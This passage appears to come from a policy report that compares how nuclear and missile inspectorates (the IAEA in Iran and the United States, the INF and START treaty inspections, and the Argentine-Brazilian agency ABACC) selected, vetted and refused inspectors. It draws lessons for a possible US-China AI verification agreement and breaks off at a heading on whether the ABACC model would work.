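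The inspectors' nationality did more damage to the Agency's credibility. If every inspector comes from a country friendly to the host, even an accurate clean report won't reassure anyone who was already suspicious. An AI inspectorate would exist mainly to reassure a suspicious rival, so it would be of little use if Beijing or Washington could keep refusing inspectors until only those from friendly countries remained.

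### Iran, from nationality to expertise

Iran has used its right of refusal more openly. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme. Diplomats said at the time that the inspectors came from Western countries that had supported the sanctions. The Agency replied, as its rules encourage, that it still had enough designated inspectors to do the work.

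In June 2010 Iran barred two more inspectors, this time accusing them of reporting falsely on its activities. The Agency said it had full confidence in both, but they did not go back. By September the Agency was complaining that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors who knew its nuclear facilities were hampering inspections. When a state uses its right of refusal to reject inspectors for their reports, rather than their nationality, it gives every remaining inspector a reason to write cautiously.

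The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany included a nationality rule. In the deal's first annex, Iran agreed to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months, and to "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The United States had broken off relations in 1980, and Canada had closed its embassy in 2012. Abbas Araghchi, one of Iran's negotiators and later its foreign minister, told the Iranian parliament that there would be no American or Canadian inspectors.

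The Obama administration accepted this, promoting the deal at home as exceptionally intrusive while conceding that no American would inspect an Iranian enrichment plant for the Agency. This is a useful precedent for an AI agreement because it shows that the United States can rely on third-country nationals to inspect an adversary. But the United States was not opening its own sites in return, had its own intelligence on Iran, and left the deal in 2018 under a president who had never trusted it. A rule based on diplomatic relations would also not stop American and Chinese nationals from inspecting each other's countries, since the two states have diplomatic relations.

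The most damaging refusal came on 16 September 2023, when Iran withdrew the designation of several inspectors, having recently removed another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, called them some of the Agency's most experienced experts, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken further, into material for a bomb. By his account, Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country. He condemned the step as disproportionate and unprecedented but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

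Press reports quoting diplomats put the number at eight, all French or German. If so, the core group had about 24 members. Eight is only 5% or 6% of the 130 to 150 designated inspectors that the 2015 deal envisaged, so the decision could look trivial on a staff list and still remove a third of the people best able to notice something odd about a centrifuge hall.

In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. That November, fourteen months after removing the inspectors, Iran told Grossi that it would consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. The rules oblige the Agency to propose replacements, but it can only choose from its own staff, who gain experience of Iran's plants mostly by inspecting them.

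### Accusations of spying, and the closed sites

Iran has long accused the Agency of working for its enemies. In 2012, after an explosion cut the power lines to the enrichment plant at Fordow, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation suggested that saboteurs might have infiltrated the Agency. The accusations intensified in June 2025, after the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later bombed them too. Iranian officials accused the Agency of preparing the ground for the attack and passing information to Israel. One member of parliament claimed that the authorities had found suspicious chips in inspectors' shoes, but Iran published no evidence for this.

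Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran afterwards gave inspectors only very limited access and declared Grossi persona non grata, according to the Swiss news report *Iran kritisiert Internationale Atomenergiebehörde scharf* (cash.ch). Inspectors did return for a while, and in November 2025 Grossi told the Board that they had visited many of the facilities the bombing had not touched (IAEA, 2025).

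The Agency stopped all its inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of a second war, and around the beginning of June it resumed them only at the Bushehr power station, as Grossi reported in another statement from the IAEA (2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but nowhere else, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years. The Agency does not know where some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, last located at the bombed sites, are now. If Iran enriched this uranium further, it would be enough for perhaps ten weapons.

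On 15 November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that he also suggested the Agency probably wanted to inspect them to assess how well American weapons had worked. But Iran's foreign ministry maintained that the country was still meeting its obligations to the Agency.

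Gharibabadi raises a real problem, though his suspicion may be a pretext. An inspector who describes a collapsed tunnel at Fordow is also describing the effect of an American bomb. Insisting on a Brazilian inspector would not help Iran, because INFCIRC/153 lets the Agency give the Board specific information about inspections in a state, and the United States sits on the Board. A host that fears the report's readers more than its author has good reason to refuse all inspectors rather than select them by nationality. Beijing might likewise refuse to open a data centre to any inspector whose notes went to a committee with an American member.

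### How the United States selects

American law also excludes some inspectors by nationality. Congress enacted Section 8162 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code in 2006 to prepare for the Additional Protocol. The section bars inspectors from entering the United States to carry out an inspection under the protocol or a related safeguards agreement if they are nationals of a country that the Secretary of State has designated as a supporter of international terrorism.

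In June 2025 the list of such countries was Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The Agency then had 13 Cubans, 7 Iranians, 4 Syrians and no North Koreans among its 1,136 professionals. The law therefore excluded at most about 2% of them, and fewer if some were not inspectors. It does not mention China or Russia, so this section does not bar a Chinese citizen working for the Agency from inspecting an American nuclear plant, although the government could still object to that person individually.

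The American rule rests on the same idea as Iran's refusals but has harmed the Agency much less. Congress excluded whole nationalities in advance, and few of the Agency's staff hold them, whereas Iran removed particular inspectors after they had come to know its plants. The American rule is a cruder security measure, however, because it excludes an Iranian who has worked blamelessly in Vienna for twenty years but not a spy with a Swiss passport.

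To protect against spies, Congress relied more on other measures in the same part of the U.S. Code. US government personnel must accompany inspectors throughout inspections under the protocol. At least every five years, the President must have the inspected sites assessed for vulnerabilities, including to foreign intelligence. Defence and Energy Department sites of direct national security significance are off limits, and nothing in the law allows anyone to show inspectors classified information.

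At civilian plants the routine is fairly relaxed. The Agency sends the inspectors' names in advance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) passes the notice to the plant's operator and sends its own staff, and the operator provides security and safety escorts, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. The government can accept this because its most sensitive nuclear work is done elsewhere. The same approach would fail for AI, because the commercial laboratories that an agreement would have to cover also hold the most valuable secrets.

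### Is the right to refuse worth its cost?

The case for letting states refuse inspectors is that they would not sign otherwise. When governments negotiated INFCIRC/153, West Germany and Japan had nuclear industries and worried that inspectors from competing countries would steal commercial secrets. The text reflects this worry in its repeated promises to protect industrial information. The Agency now inspects in more than 180 states. That does not prove that the veto brought them in, but the American law is good evidence that it mattered, since even the United States, which has done more than any other country to promote these inspections, would not accept inspectors of every nationality on its soil.

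A formal right of refusal may also change less than it appears to, because a government controls its borders and can keep an inspector out by stalling a visa application. If the treaty forbade objections, a hostile host would use such methods instead, and the Agency would be left with a dispute and no procedure for naming a replacement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, created decades later, also lets states refuse inspectors.

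The harm from refusals depends on how easily the inspectorate can replace the people it loses. If a state refused every American and Chinese citizen on the Agency's professional staff, 999 of the 1,136 people would still be available, because dozens of countries have nuclear industries and university courses in the subject. An AI inspectorate could probably replace people who count chips just as easily, but not people who can judge training code, who are much scarcer. If each rival refused the other's citizens, most of the best candidates would be ruled out.

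The Agency's rules contain no safeguard against this, because their only test is whether refusals impede inspections. An AI agreement could let each side refuse anyone it liked, as long as it always kept a minimum number of accepted inspectors in each speciality, such as five who could judge training code. A side that had accepted five could refuse a sixth without doing harm, but to remove one of the five it would first have to accept another expert of equal skill. Such a rule would have made Iran's decision of September 2023 harder to carry out, though Iran could still have barred inspectors altogether.

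Refusing an inspector also protects the host state less than it might expect, because designation only controls who may enter the country. INFCIRC/153 allows the Agency to share inspection data with any staff who need it for their duties, whatever their nationality, and gives the inspected state no veto over staff in Vienna. If an AI inspectorate had the same rules, an American engineer whom Beijing had kept out of a data centre could still read the centre's compute logs at headquarters.

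## American and Russian inspectors at each other's missile sites, 1988 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in July 1988. Iraq and Iran could turn away inspectors from unfriendly countries and still receive others, but the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that only the two of them would carry out inspections. Each side tolerated the rival's inspectors because it had its own people in the other country, who could expect to be treated as it treated the rival's.

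The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in all. Inspectors from both countries worked under the same rules. Usually in teams of ten, they counted the missiles at the other side's bases, watched the host destroy them and returned to check that the bases were empty. The Soviet Union had to open 130 sites and the United States 31, some of them in allied countries, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. In the first two months American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to the agency's figures on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

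At the end of a visit, the leaders of the inspection and escort teams signed a report of what the inspectors had found. Each government then decided for itself whether the other was complying. Unlike the Swiss and Swedish officers in Korea, the inspectors did not have to win a colleague's vote, so a disagreement could not suppress what a team had seen.

### Choosing and vetting the inspectors

In January 1988 Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which would send inspectors abroad and escort the Soviet inspectors who came to American sites. The Americans had less than six months to find several hundred people to staff it. Officials placed it in the Defense Department rather than the much smaller arms-control agency, partly because the chiefs of the armed services were worried about Soviet inspectors on their bases. The director of the FBI chose one of the new agency's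 three deputy heads, Edward Curran, whose field was counterintelligence, detecting and thwarting foreign spies.

Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, interviewed and selected the team leaders himself. Teams inside the Soviet Union would be out of direct contact with headquarters, so he looked above all for people whose judgement he trusted. Most of the first twenty had at least fifteen years of military service, and they spoke Russian. They then helped test and interview the rest of their teams.

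The American inspectors' careers must have looked suspicious to Soviet officials. Lajoie had been an army attaché in the Soviet Union and had led the American liaison mission in Berlin, whose officers toured East Germany observing Soviet forces. The Defense Intelligence College ran the inspectors' training courses. Any American who knew enough about Soviet missiles to inspect them had probably learned about them by studying the Soviet armed forces for the US government.

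General Vladimir Medvedev led the centre in the Soviet Ministry of Defence that ran the country's inspections and escorted American teams. How the Soviet Union vetted its inspectors is less clear, but it had evidently not excluded people who had worked in intelligence. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported, citing unnamed sources, that eight people with that background had come off the Soviet lists of inspectors, presumably because the Americans objected. Seven of them had been due to live in Utah as permanent inspectors. If the report was right, American officials worried much more about suspected spies who would stay for months than about those who would come for a day.

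Even an honest inspector would gather some of the same information as a spy. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* explained that American inspectors would look for other places where the Soviets might cheat, and that fences and guards around a plant would suggest it was important. Watching for such plants on the way to a missile base was therefore part of an inspector's job.

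### Resident inspectors in Utah and at Votkinsk

The treaty also allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other country for as long as 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city more than 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union, where workers had assembled SS-20 missiles, one of the banned types. The Soviets went to Magna, near Salt Lake City, where the Hercules Corporation was still using its rocket-motor plant for other work. Both groups patrolled the fence and stood at the gate to examine any vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory.

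At Magna, the hosts built a fence two miles long and nine feet high for the inspections, and trained every employee and senior manager in the treaty and in security precautions. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered or left each week. When a vehicle was large enough to hold an American missile stage, the Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check its cargo against the stage's dimensions. Lajoie told the local press that American escorts would be there "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", according to the agency's history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

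Escorts also accompanied the inspectors outside the factory. The inspectors lived in an apartment complex in Salt Lake City, and people in Utah were curious about them. They spoke to service clubs and went to sports events, and their own team leader decided which invitations to accept. According to another chapter from the Federation of American Scientists, American officials drove them there, stayed with them, and did not allow visits to private homes. The ban on home visits kept the inspectors out of conversations that an escort could not hear.

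Up to 23 of the 30 members of the American team at Votkinsk were private employees of Hughes Technical Services, which won the contract in June 1988 and had its first staff on site in mid-August. They included electronics technicians, interpreters, physician assistants and cooks. Military officers and other agency staff led the team and dealt with Soviet officials. This arrangement kept the agency small, but it left only about two months to hire and train the first contractors. They would live next to a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet intelligence would have more time to approach them than any visiting team. An AI inspectorate that hired contractors to maintain its equipment would have to vet them as carefully as its inspectors.

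Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their colleagues in Utah were treated. The two colonels who took turns commanding the American team, both former attachés in Moscow, therefore visited the Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, on many of their trips home to check. If one side imposed a petty restriction, the other could quickly impose a matching one. Both hosts therefore had a reason to treat inspectors well, as long as each side had inspectors at the other's site.

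The hardest dispute was over an American imaging machine called CargoScan. The Soviet Union was still assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty permitted, and one of its stages looked like a stage of the banned SS-20. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed letting the Americans use sensors and imaging devices to tell the two apart inside closed railcars, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists. CargoScan arrived late, and The Moscow Times (2015) reported that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify it.

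In December 1989 the two governments signed an agreement on equipment and procedures at both factories. Three months later they were arguing about CargoScan again, and Secretary of State James Baker intervened. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the protest probably the highest-level complaint so far under the treaty, although it concerned a narrow technical point. CargoScan was bound to be sensitive, since it looked inside a missile that the Soviet Union was entitled to keep. By then the Soviets had tolerated American inspectors at the gate for over a year and a half.

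The inspectors stayed at Votkinsk longer than the INF Treaty required because START I, a 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, gave them further work there. They left when START I expired in December 2009.

### The lists of names

Under START I and its 2011 successor, New START, the two governments agreed on inspectors by exchanging lists. Each could put up to 300 people on its New START list, all of them its own citizens, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The governments had to exchange lists within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force and issue visas within the next 30, so that inspections could begin on the sixtieth day. A host therefore had less than a month to object to anyone on the first list. START I explicitly allowed 20 days to answer a proposed change to a list.

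A New START host could refuse an inspector only if it had indicted, convicted or expelled the person, or had previously gotten them removed from the list for breaking inspection rules. Suspicion of spying was not enough. In a two-party treaty, the host has some reason to suspect everyone on the list, so an unlimited right of refusal would let it reject them all.

START I made an exception for resident monitors, the people who lived beside a factory, which matches the episode of 1988. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let the host reject them, or members of an aircrew, simply because it found them unacceptable. The host could reject visiting inspectors only if they had been indicted, convicted or expelled. The distinction makes sense, because an inspector who spends 24 hours at a base under escort has little chance to recruit an informer or meet one.

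A host could also reject an inspector it had already accepted if it later found that one of the permitted grounds applied or that the inspector had broken the rules. Once notified, the other government had to recall the inspector promptly and remove the name from the list. For smaller offences, the *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START let the escort complain to the team leader and, if that failed, write the complaint into the inspection report, where the team leader could answer it. Inspectors had the same right to complain about escorts.

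A government was permitted to object to an inspector it had previously expelled as a diplomat, a ground that depended partly on politics. Former attachés make good inspectors, so when Washington and Moscow each expelled 60 of the other's officials in March 2018, over the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, each also reduced the pool of people the other could later send as inspectors.

The treaties limited how fast a government could change its list, as well as how long the list could be.

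| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors on each list | 400 | 300 |
| Resident monitors on each list | 300 | none |
| Shortest interval between changes | 21 days | 45 days |
| Most inspectors added in one change | 30 | 30 |

Under START I, a government could replace its whole list of visiting inspectors in fourteen changes over at least 273 days. Under New START, it would have needed ten changes over at least 405 days. The slower pace gave the host's security service longer to check each newcomer and made escorts more likely to meet inspectors they already knew. It also made it harder to bring in a specialist at short notice, which would matter more for AI because the technology changes faster than missiles do.

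Once approved, inspectors had much the same protection as diplomats. The host could not arrest them, and START I required it to give them visas valid for at least two years, which they could use only for treaty work. In return, they had to obey local law and could not do business on the side. Their papers were inviolable, so although the host could examine equipment such as a Geiger counter, it could not read an inspector's notebook. It therefore had to protect its secrets by keeping inspectors from seeing them.

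### What happened on an inspection

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with missiles, submarines or bombers in service, and eight at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. Each country could host only one inspection at a time.

The inspecting side announced its arrival at least 32 hours ahead but did not say where it wanted to go. A team of up to ten, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language, landed at one of two agreed airports. Within four hours its leader named the site in writing. The host then had one hour to stop anything relevant from leaving the site and 24 hours to bring the team there. After a briefing of at most an hour, the escorts handed over a statement of how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened it so that they could count its warheads.

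The escorts controlled nearly everything else. Inspectors travelled at the escorts' discretion and could talk to base staff only through them. Some escorts had to come from the base, so that someone present knew what needed hiding. The inspectors wore civilian clothes and badges. The host took any photographs they wanted, and they could telephone their embassy only on the host's equipment. Their aircraft followed routes fixed in advance, and under START I the host could put its own navigator and radio operator aboard certain cargo flights that landed near a monitored factory.

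Both treaties specified the inspectors' equipment, and escorts examined it whenever it entered the country. START I allowed the host to impound any item that might do more than the inspection required. The host then had to store the item so that neither side could reach it without the other present, which also protected the inspectors against tampering by the host.

Counting the warheads was the most sensitive part of an inspection, because a warhead's shape is secret. The host covered the warheads, and inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. This form of managed access gave inspectors the count without showing them the design, but nobody has an equivalent way to shield training code during an inspection.

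Such rules work only if site staff follow them, so the Americans practised. In April and May 1988 the inspection agency staged mock inspections at American missile sites, with Americans playing the Soviet visitors and speaking Russian. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, told Harahan that it had been in the country's interest to make its mistakes then. The exercises also taught the staff of each base what to expect. Mock inspections continued under the later treaties. The American slide presentation *New START Inspection & Escort 101* includes a picture of one at a bomber base in Louisiana.

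Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister who helped negotiate the INF Treaty, later wrote that nobody had yet complained of an inspection compromising their security. He was defending his own work, and a government that discovers a leak may keep quiet about it. But many people in Washington and Moscow would have welcomed a scandal, and the Americans who objected in 1988 did so before the inspectors had arrived.

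Inspectors also promised not to make public what they learned unless both governments agreed, even after they left the job. They could still tell their own government everything, which was the purpose of sending them. This was tolerable for missiles because an inspector who remembered some lengths, serial numbers and warhead counts took home little more than the treaty entitled his government to know. Some of the 2025 and 2026 proposals would copy this model in AI companies, where an inspector could remember far more useful information.

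### Did they see enough?

Critics of both treaties worried more about what the inspectors would miss than about what they might steal. INF inspectors visited only declared sites, and they did not uncover the SS-23 missiles, a banned type, that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany. East Germany disclosed the missiles in March 1990. US sources told the Los Angeles Times that the transfer would be a violation if it had taken place after the agreement, and a State Department official said that Washington was dissatisfied with the Soviet explanation. Inspections also could not have uncovered the new Russian cruise missile over which the United States left the INF treaty in 2019, because the right to inspect had ended in 2001.

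The Senate debated New START on similar lines in 2010. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on its intelligence committee, argued that ten warhead counts a year would sample only 2% or 3% of the Russian force. He added that even with perfect cooperation, inspectors could not verify the total number of warheads, because New START allowed any missile to carry as many as would fit. Critics also disliked the loss of the resident inspectors at Votkinsk and the fall in annual inspections from 28 under START I to 18.

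In 2005 the State Department complained that some Russian covers, and the way the Russians fitted them, had kept American inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more warheads than START I allowed. A host can use a cloth or metal cover to protect a secret or to hide a violation, and the inspector may not know which.

The Obama administration replied that Russia had only about half as many sites to inspect as the Soviet Union had declared under START I, so 18 inspections covered a larger share of them than 28 had. In place of the monitors at Votkinsk, each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, which helped satellites track it. Each missile also carried a permanent serial number that inspectors could check against the declared data.

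Bond's percentage also understates how much a small sample can detect. The host had to declare the number of warheads on every missile at a base before the inspectors chose one, so a single wrong number would expose a false declaration. If Russia had 500 missiles in service and had lied about 50 of them, ten random checks in a year would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the 50, and twenty checks over two years would have about an 88% chance. If it had lied about only five, the chance in one year would fall to about 10%. These figures are slightly too high, because some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases.

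The inspections therefore guarded well against cheating at declared bases on a scale that would have changed the military balance. They guarded poorly against a few extra warheads and could not reveal a secret base, which American intelligence would have had to find by other means. An AI agreement would have less margin for error if one hidden data centre were enough to undermine it.

### How the inspections ended

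Both sides stopped their visits in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. By then they had carried out 328 inspections under New START, according to the State Department. The full quota for nine years was 324, so each had used almost every visit it was allowed. In 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years, but inspections did not resume.

By the time the United States tried to resume inspections in the summer of 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine. On 8 August the Russian foreign ministry announced that it was temporarily exempting all Russian sites from inspection. It complained that Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and that Russian inspectors had trouble getting visas, including transit visas. This, it argued, kept Russian inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. Washington replied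 that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming.

The Russian complaint had some merit. New START obliged the United States to admit Russian inspectors, but the inspections also depended on the cooperation of the countries the inspectors had to fly over, which the treaty did not bind.

Russia's remedy was much harder to defend. New START allowed a host to exempt a site temporarily in exceptional circumstances, and the American analysis of 2010 gave the examples of a natural disaster and an air base supporting a military operation. It also recorded an understanding that such exemptions would be infrequent. Russia applied the clause to all its sites at once. It then postponed a meeting in Cairo that November at which the two sides could have discussed visas and flights, which suggests that it wanted to keep the grievance at least as much as to resolve it.

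In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach of the treaty. On 21 February Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the treaty's weapons limits. He argued that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect those bases. Iran later raised a similar objection to inspectors at its bombed nuclear sites.

The United States retaliated on 1 June 2023 by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refusing pending applications, and cancelling the standing clearances for their aircraft. Neither government had needed to object to any inspector by name. The narrow grounds for objection had protected individuals from arbitrary refusal, but they could not keep inspections going, since each side admitted the other's inspectors only because it could send its own.

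In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a new treaty rather than a continuation of the old limits. By then, no inspector had travelled in either direction under New START for almost six years.

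## Argentina and Brazil: a joint agency whose inspectors cross the border

Argentina and Brazil also inspect each other's most sensitive plants, but through an organisation they own together, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It sends inspectors from each country to nuclear sites in the other, and during a mission they answer to the agency, not to their governments. ABACC began inspecting in 1992 and says it completed its full programme even during the coronavirus pandemic, which ended American and Russian visits for good.

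### From rival programmes to a joint agency

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both had learned to enrich uranium without international inspection. Argentina announced that it had this ability in 1983, and Brazil did so in 1987. Each had reason to wonder whether the other was working towards a bomb.

Argentina and Brazil reduced their suspicion of each other gradually. A nuclear cooperation agreement of 1980 had little effect at first beyond radiation protection and safety. In 1987 a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and some months later Argentine enrichment experts saw Brazil's plant near Iperó. In July 1990 the two governments asked their technical staff to write a common set of rules for nuclear accounting.

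Marco Marzo, then one of ABACC's Brazilian officers, recalled in a mid-1990s talk, *Afternoon Session*, that at first nobody had mentioned a joint agency. He and his colleagues expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. In January 1991 the two sides exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material and began trial inspections on that basis. They did not sign the treaty that created ABACC until July.

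### Who inspects whom

A Commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians governs ABACC. It oversees a Secretariat of twelve professionals, six from each country. An Argentine and a Brazilian hold the two top posts and swap them every year. Agustín Arbor González, an Argentine, signed ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) as Secretary, and Marzo signed the next one. According to Marzo's earlier account, each technical department also had one officer from each country.

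The even split on ABACC's Commission could have led to deadlocks like those of the Korean commission, but the Commission does not vote on individual inspections. Under the founding treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2000), the Secretariat chooses the inspectors, instructs them and evaluates their reports. It must tell the Commission immediately if it finds a discrepancy. Two commissioners could perhaps still block a formal finding against their own country, but the other two would already know what the inspectors had found.

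Each government proposes experts as inspectors, the Commission puts the qualified ones on a list, and the Secretariat calls them in for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. The list had about 70 names in the mid-1990s and 103 in 2018, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2018* (2020). By the end of 2024 it had 100. The figures below come from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

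| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals on the list of inspectors | 47 | 53 |
| Nationals called in during the year | 28 | 27 |
| Inspections hosted | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections among them | 2 | 15 |
| Visits hosted to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days hosted | 156 | 387 |

Brazil hosted more inspector-days mainly because its Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel into dry storage from April to September, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. If the inspectors on the list did all the work, each Argentine called in spent about 14 days at Brazilian sites and each Brazilian about 6 at Argentine ones. Preparation and report-writing roughly doubled the time, but the average inspector still worked for ABACC for only about 22 days in the year.

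### Part-timers from the neighbour's nuclear industry

For the rest of the year the inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry. Their country pays their salaries all year, and ABACC covers their travel costs and pays what Marzo called a very good daily allowance. The Secretariat's own officers were better protected from pressure at home. ABACC paid them about twice the normal salary for such work, partly to make them independent.

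The government that proposes an inspector does most of the vetting. The treaty requires only that inspectors be "duly qualified" and prescribes no background checks. Unlike the IAEA's agreements, it gives the host no separate procedure for objecting to a named person. But each country's two commissioners take part in approving the other's nominees, so each country can presumably block someone it distrusts before that person is listed.

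The treaty forbids inspectors to reveal confidential information even after they have left the job, but it leaves each country to punish its own nationals. If an Argentine inspector took secrets home from a Brazilian plant, Brazil would have to rely on Argentine courts, even if Argentina had benefited from the leak.

Both governments accepted these terms partly because industry experts make better inspectors. Marzo said ABACC tried to pair a specialist in nuclear accounting with someone who designed or ran the kind of plant being inspected. At a fuel factory, the first would check the books and measurements while the second looked for undeclared changes to the equipment. Full-time inspectors would slowly lose their familiarity with how a plant runs.

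An inspector's loyalty to his own country is also useful here. Carlos Feu Alvim argued in a nuclear trade magazine that inspectors have a natural motive to stop a neighbour from building nuclear weapons. The Polish officers in Korea had the opposite incentive, because their government sided with the state they were inspecting. An Argentine who overlooked a Brazilian bomb programme would be endangering Argentina. ABACC has applied the same principle to laboratories by sending samples from Brazilian plants to Argentina for analysis and Argentine samples to Brazil, although Marzo complained that transporting them was difficult and expensive.

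Marzo gave another reason, which he admitted others might not believe. He said so few people in the two countries knew how to enrich uranium or extract plutonium that they all knew one another, and nearly all of them worked for ABACC as inspectors or advisers. A secret programme would have had to recruit from this group. The argument is reasonable for a scientific community that small, but it depends on the scientists being willing to report their friends.

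### How Brazil protected its centrifuges

Brazil had the most to hide because its plant near Iperó enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Argentina's plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces the gas through porous barriers. An Argentine enrichment expert was therefore well qualified to inspect the Brazilian plant but also well placed to learn from it.

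Inspectors can check most of what matters without seeing inside a centrifuge, by weighing and sampling the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. If 1,000 kilograms went in, 1,000 kilograms should have come out or still be in the equipment. But an operator could use a hidden pipe to feed in undeclared uranium and draw off the product, and the declared accounts would still balance.

Brazil and the IAEA later disagreed about how much of the equipment inspectors needed to see. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges at its commercial plant in Resende, and in 2004 the IAEA asked for a better view. They agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and valves while the centrifuges stayed hidden. Brazil could also show sensitive drawings to IAEA inspectors on Brazilian or ABACC premises instead of sending copies to Vienna.

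The plant near Iperó was harder to inspect because it was on a naval base, with other military secrets close by. ABACC nevertheless began unannounced inspections there in early 1995. Marzo's Argentine counterpart would tell him that an inspection was likely within the next four weeks and then organise it alone, so that Marzo, as a Brazilian, did not know the day. Usually an Argentine inspector and an Argentine ABACC officer made the trip, for which they needed no visa. The operator had a list of people authorised to make such visits and could delay the inspectors at the gate for at most two hours.

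This procedure helped keep surprise inspections secret from the host country's own nationals inside the agency, but Marzo still knew roughly when to expect a visit. ABACC relied on his promise to keep quiet.

Both countries also kept a large exception for submarines. The treaty covers military as well as civilian nuclear work, but it suspends inspections of uranium while a country uses it to power a vessel. ABACC records only the total amount and composition of that uranium, and inspections resume when it returns to other uses.

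### What the IAEA adds

In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed a further agreement with the IAEA. It came into force in March 1994 and made the IAEA a second inspectorate for the same plants. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) requires the two organisations to work together where they can, but each must reach its own conclusions, and the IAEA must also make its own measurements. Argentina and Brazil may object to individual IAEA inspectors much as other states do, but they object through ABACC.

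The IAEA mainly guards against collusion. ABACC can persuade each country that the other is not building a bomb, but it gives Chile or the United States less reason to believe either one. Two governments that both wanted a weapon, or merely wanted to avoid embarrassment, could agree to overlook each other's violations. Inspectors from elsewhere make that much harder. For the same reason, the IAEA would not simply accept the two countries' first declarations of their nuclear material. Marzo said the agency was especially careful to look for omissions because of its recent experience in South Africa, which had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

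The IAEA's involvement also adds to the consequences of being found in breach. Under the bilateral treaty, a country that found the other in serious breach could suspend or end the agreement and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The IAEA's Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which would involve other countries in the dispute.

Having two inspectorates was wasteful at first. Marzo described five or six inspectors crowding into a very small laboratory that held a few kilograms of material. IAEA inspectors brought their own measuring instruments from Vienna and borrowed ABACC's only when theirs broke. By 2024 the two organisations were sharing equipment and carrying out joint inspections, and ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. This saves money but makes the second check less independent, because someone who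 tampers with a shared camera may deceive both organisations.

ABACC can be much quicker than the IAEA. Once, when a plant operator refused to give inspectors some information, ABACC's Secretary faxed the four commissioners. One of them told his foreign minister, the minister told the president, and the president ordered the operator to cooperate. ABACC had the information within a week, whereas the IAEA might have waited three months for its Board to meet. The appeal worked only because the president wanted ABACC to succeed.

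### Would it work for the United States and China?

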